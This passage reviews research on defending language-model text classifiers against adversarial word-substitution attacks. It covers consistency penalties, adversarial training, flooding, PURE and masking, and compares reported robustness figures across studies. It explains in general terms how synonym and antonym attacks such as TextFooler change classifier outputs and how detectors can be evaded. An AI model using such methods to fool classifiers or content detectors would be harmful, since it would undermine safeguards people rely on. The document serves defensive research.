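Consistency methods differ mainly in how they change the input. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, searched for the small shift of the input that changes the model's output the most. They named the resulting measure of stability local distributional smoothness (LDS). The adversarial training is called "virtual" because it uses the model's own prediction in place of the true label.

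The search can't begin at the original input because the divergence there is 0, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) find the direction with a fast approximation, and training takes at most three times the usual computation. They keep the prediction on the original input as a fixed target.

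TRADES, the image method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, starts its search from a small random shift and lets training change both outputs. On CIFAR-10, increasing the penalty's weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. In their example of alternating strips, an extremely strong penalty leads to a classifier that always answers "positive" and is therefore perfectly consistent.

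*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of penalty to fine-tuning language models, to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. It shifts the embeddings and adds the KL divergences in both directions. A further penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. The method limits each shift to 0.00001 in each coordinate, so better results on ordinary text are weak evidence of resistance to synonyms.

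The text doesn't have to change at all. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, pass the same text through the network twice. Because dropout is random, the two outputs, P₁ and P₂, differ. The loss is

−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y) + (α / 2) × ( KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁) )

If the two passes assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first two terms of the loss are 0.11 and 0.51, and the penalty is 0.27 × α. R-Drop raised BERT-base's average score on eight GLUE tasks from 82.9 to 84.1. Since both passes use the same words, the method doesn't train the model on word substitutions.

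In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) rewrite the text instead. Their method, UDA, combines a few labelled texts with many unlabelled ones. It machine-translates each unlabelled text into French and back, and trains the model to label both versions the same way. With only 20 labelled IMDB reviews, UDA had an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had used 25,000.

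Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph in which a line joins two texts if rewriting can turn one into the other. Consistency spreads a known label along the lines, so one labelled text is enough for a whole connected group. With m labelled texts, the probability that the method can't work out the label of a new text is

sum over groups of Pᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)^m

where Pᵢ is the share of texts in group i. With 20 labelled texts and ten equal groups, the probability is 12%. If more varied rewriting merges them into five equal groups, it falls to about 1%.

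By the formula, rewriting helps most when it connects as many texts as possible, but this assumes that rewriting never changes the correct label. A single rewrite that does change it can connect a group of positive reviews to a group of negative ones, so that labels spread between them. Such links arise easily, as Jia and colleagues found when they followed chains of synonyms from "good" to "terrible".

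Xie and colleagues reduce this risk in topic classification by replacing only uninformative words. In their image experiments, they also applied the consistency penalty only to inputs on which the model was confident. This prevents training from extending low-confidence predictions to altered inputs, but it can still extend predictions that are confident and wrong.

Rewriting text can improve performance on clean text even when it destroys the meaning. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) gave each word a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word from the vocabulary. With ten labelled texts per class and many unlabelled ones, this worked at least as well as back-translation on three collections of reviews.

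Lowell and colleagues also tested a medical task, in which the model reads sentences from a clinical trial and judges whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Compared with training on the labelled texts alone, back-translation reduced the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, by 7.5 points, while random replacement raised it by 6 points. They point out that the translation models had not been trained on scientific text.

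These gains can't come from learning which sentences are paraphrases, since replacing words at random rarely produces a paraphrase. The model may instead learn to rely on many words at once. But the same training encourages it to keep its answer when another word replaces "not" or "lowered".

A penalty on random changes doesn't necessarily help against attacks either. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, added two kinds of penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 55.2% accuracy under attack. A penalty comparing two randomly altered versions of each image raised clean accuracy to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under attack to 53.1%. Attacking both altered versions before comparing them improved both figures over adversarial training alone, to 86.5% and 56.4%.

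### How smoothness can cost fit

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compare adversarial training and a consistency penalty on a problem small enough to solve by hand. A model predicts a number y as θ × x, and training has to find the slope θ. With a fixed perturbation δ, the losses for one data point are

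adversarial training: (θx − y)² + (θ(x + δ) − y)²

consistency: (θx − y)² + (θ(x + δ) − θx)²

The last term of the consistency loss simplifies to θ²δ², so the penalty depends only on how steep the line is. Minimising the average losses gives

adversarial training: θ = mean of (2xy + δy) / mean of (x² + (x + δ)²)

consistency: θ = mean of xy / (mean of x² + δ²)

Suppose the true slope is 0.5, δ is 0.5, and the inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. If any noise in y averages out, the mean of xy is 0.5 and the mean of y is 0. The estimates are then

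adversarial training: θ = 1 / (1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.44

consistency: θ = 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Ordinary least squares gives the true slope of 0.5. Both methods make the line flatter, and the consistency penalty flattens it more. A completely flat line would be perfectly consistent, but it would predict the same value for every input.

The average losses show where the difference comes from. Apart from a constant for the noise, they are

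adversarial training: 2 × (θ − 0.5)² + 0.25θ²

consistency: (θ − 0.5)² + 0.25θ²

Both methods use the same term to flatten the line, but adversarial training counts the error in fit twice. Halving the weight of the consistency penalty would give the same slope of 0.44. The gap between 0.40 and 0.44 therefore comes from the weighting and doesn't show that consistency methods always fit the data less well.

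The result also depends on shifting every input by the same amount in the same direction. With normally distributed inputs, no noise and an attacker who can choose the direction separately for each input, adversarial training recovers the slope of 0.5 exactly, while the consistency penalty still gives 0.40. Altinisik and colleagues also ran simulations that used a gradient attack to set the shifts. The estimates from adversarial training varied less between runs, but those from the consistency method were more accurate at the higher of two noise levels.

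In this example, perturbing x by 0.5 changes the true value of y by 0.25. Both methods flatten the line because they train the model as though y should stay the same.

### Ignoring too little and ignoring too much

When an input changes slightly, a model can err by changing its answer although the correct label is the same, as in the attacks described so far, or by keeping its answer although the correct label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call inputs that cause the first error "sensitivity adversarial examples" and those that cause the second "invariance adversarial examples". They argue that training against sensitivity examples can make a model more vulnerable to invariance examples.

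Their argument starts by measuring the size of a change, such as by the number of words replaced. For example, in the sentence "the film is never dull", replacing two words can give "the movie is never boring", which means the same, while replacing only one can give "the film is always dull", which means the opposite. Any limit on the number of replaced words that allows the first change also allows the second. A model trained to keep its answer under every change within that limit would have to classify "the film is always dull" as positive.

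A synonym list avoids this error, because "always" is not a synonym of "never". But no list is perfect, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of similarity would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. By their definition, a perfect measure would place any two inputs with the same correct label closer together than two inputs with different labels. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new text by comparing it with one example of each label.

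Although the proof rules out a perfect measure, an imperfect one could still be useful. A cautious synonym list can exclude nearly all changes of meaning, but it leaves the model unprotected against many harmless rewordings.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST digits with a certified model, which was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images when an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit to try to make people read them as different digits, then asked 40 people to label the results.

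On 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labels people gave the altered images 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another.

Undefended models also make this mistake, though less often. Among automatically altered images that people read as a different digit, an undefended model agreed with people on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended models. Training on rotated and shifted images as well as pixel perturbations reduced the problem, but models trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

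A model that ignores real changes in meaning may still have high clean accuracy. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains few images that lie between two digits. A crude cue, such as the number of bright pixels, can then be both robust and useful for recognising an 8. Similarly, collections of reviews rarely contain two reviews that differ only by one antonym.

### Synonym training and antonym attacks

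In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, the certified method that randomly swaps words for synonyms, then tested the models against two kinds of attack. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer after any number of synonym substitutions. An antonym attack replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

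Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct label, so Chen, Ji and Evans chose two tasks in which it usually does. In MNLI, they used the antonym attack only on pairs in which one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. In QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, they used only the duplicates. For example, two duplicate questions about how to gain weight are no longer duplicates if "gain" becomes "lose" in one of them.

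The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the antonym attack and then the synonym attack. Lower is better for both. The last column gives the results for the remedy that Chen, Ji and Evans propose.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5 / 36.6 | 56.5 / 21.7 | 63.3 / 10.6 | 34.3 / 25.7 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9 / 30.9 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 33.0 / 27.5 |
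| BERT, QQP | 44.9 / 21.2 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 16.2 / 15.7 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5 / 18.9 | 42.4 / 13.0 | 46.1 / 4.9 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

SAFER greatly reduced the success rate of synonym attacks but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points. In three of the four cases, clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, so measuring clean accuracy alone would have missed the increased vulnerability. Training with smaller batches made the model more resistant to synonym attacks but more vulnerable to antonym attacks.

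However, most of the weakness was there before the robustness training. Ordinary models kept their answers in 41% to 57% of antonym attacks. Some of these "failures" may be correct answers, because an antonym can leave the label unchanged. Chen, Ji and Evans give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". If "great" becomes "bad", the sentence still implies that the speaker wants outdoor activities.

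The trade-off is also not universal. A2T, a milder method, raised the success of antonym attacks by at most 2 points, and for BERT on QQP it reduced their success by almost 9 points. Chen, Ji and Evans also tested attacks that add or remove a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER made models more vulnerable to these attacks on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

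SAFER trains on reworded texts with their original labels and has no consistency penalty, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about consistency regularisation. A penalty that used the same synonyms would also train the model to keep its predictions stable when words are swapped, and it would probably carry a similar risk. When a rewording reverses the meaning, the penalty trains the model to repeat its prediction for the original text. That prediction is usually the original label, which adversarial training would also use even though it no longer fits.

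### Training on both kinds of change

Balanced Adversarial Training shows the model antonyms as well as synonyms. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the internal representations of similar inputs together and pushes those of different inputs apart. The version in the table adds this term to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight:

max( 0, d(original, synonym version) + m − d(original, antonym version) )

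Here d is the distance between two representations, and m is the margin by which the antonym version should be further from the original than the synonym version is. The experiments used distances between 0 and 1 and a margin of 1. If the synonym version is 0.1 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 away, the term is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Moving the antonym version to a distance of 0.9 reduces the term to 0.2.

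On MNLI, this reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% and that of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.0% to 84.7%. Both kinds of robustness also improved in the other three cases, so improving one does not always weaken the other. But the model was still much more vulnerable to synonym attacks than with SAFER, which had cut their success rate to 10.6%.

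The method's training and evaluation both replaced words with antonyms. A model could do well on this test by learning to change its answer whenever it detects an antonym, even when the correct label stays the same. Testing the model on sentences like the one about the weather, with labels checked by people, would show whether it has learned which changes affect the label.

### When the attacker has to keep the meaning

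The objection matters less for some uses, such as detecting harmful content. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* points out that people who want to spread hateful messages must keep the meaning when they try to evade a detector. Rewriting a threat as "It's okay" would get past the detector but remove the threat. The paper's method therefore uses a language model to write several paraphrases of each message and averages the detector's outputs over them. Ignoring changes in wording is the right aim here, provided that the language model preserves the meaning.

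Too much stability could still harm other users of such a system. A detector that gives the same answer to "I want to hurt you" and "I never want to hurt you" would catch the threat but also block the harmless message. In other uses, the attacker gains from a change that the model ignores. For example, someone who changes "refundable" to "non-refundable" in a contract would benefit if the model checking it treated the two versions as the same.

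## What the defences gain and cost when compared on the same data

Researchers usually test a new defence on datasets and attacks they choose themselves, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. In each of three larger comparisons, researchers trained BERT in many ways on the same data and measured clean accuracy and robustness. Their results differ even for PGD on embeddings, the simplest of the methods. PGD mostly raised clean accuracy in two comparisons but lowered it by about three points on SST-2 in the third.

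### Eight ways to train BERT on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on MR with ordinary training and seven alternatives. Two of these, back-translation and SSMBA, add reworded texts before training starts, without attacking the model. SSMBA rewords a text by hiding some words and filling the gaps with a language model. Another three, A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, train on texts that an attack has rewritten. BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose the replacement words. The last two perturb the embeddings, either with PGD adversarial training or with a consistency penalty (LDS).

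They then attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, a particle-swarm search, and BAE, another attack that takes its replacements from BERT. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks, clean accuracy on the training source, and accuracy on Yelp, all in per cent.

| Training | MR: attack success | MR: clean | MR: Yelp | IMDB: attack success | IMDB: clean | IMDB: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
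| Ordinary | 62.0 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 93.49 | 91.24 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 61.0 | 93.49 | 91.17 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 93.44 | 91.50 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 92.59 | 89.97 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 49.2 | 92.70 | 89.15 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 52.6 | 92.63 | 90.04 |
| Consistency (LDS) | 61.5 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 93.24 | 92.09 |
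| PGD | 60.5 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 93.80 | 92.11 |

Training on BERT-Attack's rewrites of MR lowered the average attack success rate by 5.9 points, but accuracy on Yelp fell by 6.7 points. Clean accuracy on MR fell by only 0.7 points, so a test on MR alone would not have shown most of the loss. The consistency penalty also lowered accuracy on Yelp, by 5.3 points, while raising it on MR by 1.2.

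PGD raised clean accuracy on MR by 1.3 points, or about 14 of the 1,066 test reviews, and also raised accuracy on Yelp. It increased average attack success on IMDB but made little difference on MR, where it had opposite effects on two attacks. It cut A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, further than any of the methods that train on rewritten text, but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%. This fits the earlier tests with strict and loose versions of TextFooler, in which PGD training helped only against the strict one.

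Back-translation did best overall on IMDB. It cut average attack success by 22 points and left accuracy almost unchanged on IMDB and Yelp. The success rates and clean accuracy imply that accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from about 18% to 51%. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacked texts gives better robustness than non-adversarial augmentation, but their IMDB results contradict this. They suggest that good and varied rewordings are easier to generate for long reviews, which would explain why back-translation helped less on MR.

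The paper defines attack success as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of samples, but the denominator is almost certainly the number of texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. TextFooler's success rate against the PGD model is 87.8%, while that model's clean accuracy is 86.59%. An attack can succeed only on texts that the model first classified correctly, so its success rate over all samples couldn't be higher than the clean accuracy.

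To explain why PGD improved clean accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT to label parts of speech and looked for neurons that specialise in one label. They checked whether the words that activated these neurons most strongly actually had that label. Across eight labels, 66% of the words matched with PGD and 46% with ordinary training, but for past-tense verbs, all five words matched with ordinary training and none with PGD. A classifier that used only the ten highest-ranked neurons improved from 34.2% to 35.3% with PGD. This is weak evidence about why a sentiment classifier improved, because the analysis used a different task.

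### Eight defences on full test sets

Wang and Lin tested eight defences on four classification datasets: SST-2, MR, MRPC (which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases) and SciTail (which asks whether one sentence follows from another). They attacked every text in the test sets, whereas many earlier studies attacked only a small sample. The next table shows their results for BERT on SST-2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
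|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% |

Neither clean accuracy nor robustness under TextFooler changed much. Even with TAVAT, the attack changed the model's prediction on nearly nine in ten of the sentences it had classified correctly. Label smoothing did slightly better than the embedding methods, without running any attack during training. Its adversarial version moves a little of the target probability to the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Two versions of temperature scaling, which changes how confident the model becomes during training, raised accuracy under TextFooler to more than 40%, though part of that gain may come from confidence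 scores that mislead the attack.

Wang and Lin also tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and BGE-M3, a larger model built to embed whole texts. Averaging their results for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT over the four datasets gives the following changes from ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | +0.5 | +5.3 |
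| RoBERTa | 124 million | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | +0.6 | +1.4 |

The gain in robustness almost disappears outside BERT. Even for BGE-M3, nearly all of the gain comes from SciTail, where accuracy under attack rose by about five points, compared with an average of 0.1 points on the other three datasets. PGD made DeBERTa less robust on MR, where accuracy under TextFooler fell from 9.94% to 5.35%.

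TextFooler did much less damage to undefended models on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, it lowered the accuracy of an undefended RoBERTa from 71.24% to 57.98%. TAVAT raised accuracy under attack to 62.33% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CSQA, a broader set of questions, no embedding method gained more than half a point.

### Stronger perturbations on SST-2

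In their 2025 work on adaptive adversarial training, Zhu and colleagues compared defences using a step size of 0.04, where their earlier sweep had shown a clear trade-off. They tested the models against TextFooler and other attacks, and on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial texts. These are their results for BERT on SST-2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | AdvGLUE |
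|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% | 26.83% | 31.32% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 32.22% | 39.13% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 34.06% | 30.13% |
| TAVAT | 91.40% | 11.93% | 35.89% | 32.00% |
| SMART | 91.78% | 10.45% | 30.15% | 23.54% |
| TRADES | 87.19% | 9.46% | 29.53% | 30.99% |
| Adaptive PGD | 88.99% | 16.06% | 35.68% | 43.44% |
| Adaptive TAVAT | 91.51% | 18.46% | 39.60% | 39.42% |

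As in the sweep, PGD lost about 3 points of clean accuracy and gained about 5 points under TextFooler. TRADES lost 5.1 points of clean accuracy and gained only 1.3 under TextFooler. Its penalty for inconsistent answers was designed for images, where it improved robustness far more. SMART, which uses a similar penalty with tiny perturbations, lost little clean accuracy, but on AdvGLUE it scored nearly eight points lower than ordinary training.

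The adaptive versions use Zhu and colleagues' own method, which multiplies the perturbation from each attack step by a weight. Training adjusts these weights to raise the loss and the model's parameters to lower it. On SST-2, the method raised accuracy under TextFooler by 3.1 points for PGD and 6.5 for TAVAT. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the method did not recover what PGD had already lost. On IMDB and AG News, the effect on accuracy under TextFooler ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.5.

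Some of the figures outside SST-2 may be copying errors. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the adaptive TAVAT model has the same accuracy under TextFooler as on SST-2, 18.46%. Two figures for ordinary TAVAT on QNLI also match the adaptive model's SST-2 figures to the second decimal. Such matches are unlikely in separate experiments.

### Why the comparisons disagree

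Perturbation size explains part of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues took three PGD steps and limited the perturbation's total length to 0.003. Wang and Lin took five steps of length 0.03, which can move the embeddings by up to 0.15, 50 times as far. It isn't surprising that PGD with a limit as small as 0.003 left clean accuracy intact and gave no protection against TextFooler.

Step size is a weaker explanation for the gap between Wang and Lin's results and those of Zhu and colleagues. A step of 0.04 is only a third longer than one of 0.03, yet PGD raised BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 by 1.1 points in Wang and Lin's experiment and lowered it by 3.2 in Zhu and colleagues'. The amount of training data may matter more. Wang and Lin used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training texts, while Zhu and colleagues used one with 67,349. All four of Wang and Lin's classification datasets have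 fewer than 25,000 training examples. The earlier results for FreeLB and TAVAT showed that embedding perturbations improve clean accuracy most when data are scarce. With ten times as much data, there is less overfitting to prevent, so any loss of accuracy from the perturbations may become noticeable.

The training procedures also differed. Wang and Lin trained for four epochs, while Zhu and colleagues trained for ten. Wang and Lin also chose the learning rate that gave the best clean accuracy on a validation set, which favours models that do well on unattacked text. To separate the effects of step size, amount of data and length of training, researchers would have to vary them one at a time.

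Chance also makes the defences hard to compare. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead researcher as Wang and Lin's paper, repeated several of that paper's tests with the same attack library and the default settings of the same defence library. This time, PGD lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 by 0.9 points instead of raising it by 1.1, and accuracy under TextFooler was 12.63% instead of 8.73%. If such similar experiments can differ by two points on clean text and four under attack, many of the differences between defences in these tables are too small to support a ranking.

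#### Wrong labels

According to Altinisik and colleagues, training on attacked texts lowers accuracy because some rewrites change the meaning but keep the old label. If they are right, methods that take replacement words from BERT should lower accuracy more than A2T's synonym search does.

Their results only partly support this. For models trained on MR, accuracy on Yelp was lower with A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack than with A2T, but on MR's own test set A2T did worst of the three. On IMDB, all three had almost the same clean accuracy. Wrong labels may therefore contribute to the drop in accuracy on new sources, but they can't easily explain the drop on the original one.

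They also blame noisy labels for the weak robustness of the consistency penalty, since reviews often express mixed opinions while the labels allow only "positive" or "negative". This explanation is less convincing because PGD adversarial training was more robust on both datasets, even though it relies on the labels more than the consistency method does and so should be harmed at least as much by noise in them.

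#### Similarity between the training attack and the test attack

A defence usually looks best when the test attack resembles the one used in training. Zhu and colleagues showed this by attacking the SST-2 training set with TextFooler and adding the resulting texts to the training data for adaptive PGD. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5% on SST-2, and from 16.8% to 45.3% in a similar experiment on QNLI. No change to the embedding perturbations in any of the three comparisons had nearly as large an effect.

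Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to leaked knowledge of the attack. Attacks often draw on the same synonym lists, so a model trained on one attack's output learns replacements that other attacks also use. Testing with a differently named attack doesn't fully remove this advantage, so their main comparison leaves out methods that train on attack output.

However, training with similar synonyms is not enough to protect a model from an attack. A2T and TextFooler find synonyms in much the same way, but in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, A2T training reduced TextFooler's success rate by only 4.2 points on MR and increased it by 5.9 points on IMDB. A2T's changes may be too mild to prepare a model for TextFooler, as in Yoo and Qi's own results.

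Adding TextFooler's texts also raised clean accuracy on SST-2 from 89.0% to 92.7%, removing the loss that PGD had caused. Greater robustness therefore does not always mean lower accuracy. But most of the gain in robustness may hold only against attackers who use similar replacements.

#### Models and datasets

RoBERTa has only 14% more parameters than BERT but gained about five points less in Wang and Lin's benchmark, so model size does not explain why RoBERTa and DeBERTa gained so little. Differences in pretraining are a more likely cause. With the larger steps that Zhu and colleagues used, PGD raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.2% to 11.5% and DeBERTa's from 12.6% to 14.0%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points for both models, compared with 3.2 for BERT. RoBERTa and DeBERTa may require larger perturbations than BERT does, and may lose less clean accuracy from them.

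Altinisik and colleagues call their model BERT-small and list its size as a limitation. But its clean accuracy on MR was 85.27%, close to the 85.55% that Wang and Lin measured for BERT-base, so size is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results.

The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of defence. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues' tests, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 6.0 points on MR but by 21.6 on SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Undefended BERT also varied widely in Wang and Lin's benchmark, keeping 44.45% accuracy under TextFooler on SciTail but 2.32% on MRPC. An average over several datasets therefore depends heavily on which ones it includes.

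### Training time

Defences also differ in how much computation they need. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022, *Flooding-X*), Altinisik and colleagues, and Wang and Lin each timed several of them. The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Training | Altinisik and colleagues (BERT, IMDB) | Liu and colleagues (BERT, SST-2) | Wang and Lin (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
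| Back-translation | 2.7 | – | – |
| A2T | 20.3 | – | – |
| BERT-Attack | 18.9 | – | – |
| PGD | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | – | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | – | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Searching for replacement words takes by far the most time. A2T was designed to need little computation, but it still took nearly 27 hours on IMDB, compared with 79 minutes for ordinary training. Back-translation took three and a half hours because it rewrites each text only once, before training begins. On IMDB, it produced a more robust model than the methods that attack the model during training, and it was about seven times faster.

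The training time of embedding methods depends mainly on the number of attack steps. Altinisik and colleagues used three, while the other two teams used five. In Wang and Lin's tests on MRPC, PGD took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues' adaptive weights added 1% to 20% to the training time of the method they modified.

### Flooding-X

Attacking a model during training takes extra computation, so researchers have looked for defences that need no attacks. Flooding-X uses flooding, which stops the training loss from falling far below a level b, and adds a rule for choosing b.

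The rule compares how the model learns from different batches of training texts. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on two batches, a small training step of size ε on the first changes the loss on the second by about

−ε × (g₁ · g₂)

When the product of two batches' gradients is positive, learning from one batch also helps with the other. Once the product becomes negative on average, learning from one batch makes the model worse on others, which is a sign of overfitting. Flooding-X sets b to the training loss at about that point.

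Liu and colleagues reported that this raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attack from 10.8% to 34.9%, more than twice the figure for PGD. Clean accuracy also rose, from 92.7% to 93.1%. Later experiments did not reproduce the gain.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 10.8% | 34.9% |
| Zhu and Rao, 2023 | 7.0% | 4.1% to 7.5% |
| Wang and Lin, 2025 | 6.6% | 11.6% |
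| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 6.3% | 4.1% |

Zhu and Rao tried three flood levels between 0.0125 and 0.05, and none helped by more than half a point. A poor choice of flood level might explain some of the failures, since Liu and colleagues found that even a slight change could greatly alter robustness. But a defence that works only at one carefully chosen level is of limited use. Wang and Lin also found that accuracy on clean text fell by 1.7 points.

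Some of the agreement between these papers is weaker confirmation than it seems. On AG News under TextFooler, Zhu and colleagues report 20.5% for undefended BERT, 37.2% for PGD, 32.3% for FreeLB and 39.7% for TAVAT, after rounding. Liu and colleagues had published the same four figures three years earlier. Separate training runs almost never agree so closely, so the two sets of results are probably not independent.

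### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called PURE, which changes the model itself and then uses ordinary fine-tuning. BERT's last layer produces one vector for each token in a text. These vectors often have a large part in common, and PURE removes it. If X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors and v is the direction in which they are largest overall, PURE replaces X with

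X − (Xv)vᵀ

If a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the large value the tokens share but keeps the difference between them. The model then combines the remaining vectors into one vector for the whole text and classifies it. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading information more evenly therefore leaves fewer weaknesses.

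In a comparison of PURE with ten other ways of training BERT, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attack was 30.37% with PURE, 18.07% with the next best method (adversarial label smoothing) and 6.32% with ordinary training. SAFER, the certified method based on random synonyms, reached 7.58%. Adding up to four attacked versions of each training text also left BERT less robust than PURE did, and the benefit levelled off as more were added.

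Wang and colleagues say PURE's clean accuracy is on a par with that of other methods. Clean accuracy was unchanged on MR but fell by 1.2 points on SST-2, 2.6 on SICK (another task about whether one sentence follows from another) and 3.5 on CR, a set of customer reviews. Over six datasets, PURE lost an average of 1.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 25.5 points under TextFooler, while PGD lost 0.5 and gained 11.4. PURE improved robustness much more than PGD did, but it gained about 15 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with about 22 for PGD.

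The method worked less well on Qwen2.5, a newer model trained to generate text. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 91.43%. Removing the five largest directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.73% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.64%. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models spread information over several important directions, so an attack can use more than one of them.

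### Masking suspicious words

Other recent papers report even larger gains. In *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report improvements in accuracy of 3.8% to 20.7% over six other methods. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report large gains with no loss of clean accuracy.

During training, Defensive Dual Masking adds several copies of the symbol BERT uses for a hidden word to the start of each text, so that the model learns to classify texts that contain them. When the model later classifies a new text, the method uses the same symbol to replace the 20% of words in the text that were rarest in the training data. Attackers often replace a common word with a rarer synonym, so this removes many of their changes.

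The following figures compare ordinary BERT with the defended version.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6% → 91.9% | 4.6% → 63.3% |
| AG News | 92.8% → 92.8% | 19.1% → 82.3% |
| IMDB | 91.4% → 91.9% | 10.3% → 76.3% |
| MR | 85.7% → 86.0% | 6.5% → 55.2% |

In Yang and colleagues' method, masking rare words and the special training both contribute to robustness. On SST-2, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 41.7% with masking alone and 30.4% with the special training alone. Robustness was usually highest when about 20% of the words were masked and declined above 30%, probably because the text had lost too much of its meaning.

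The comparison with other defences is less reliable because most of their figures come from the papers that introduced them. For example, the figure given for Flooding-X on SST-2 is the original 34.9%, although later tests found between 4% and 13%. The results also come from 1,000 selected texts per dataset, whereas Wang and Lin attacked full test sets.

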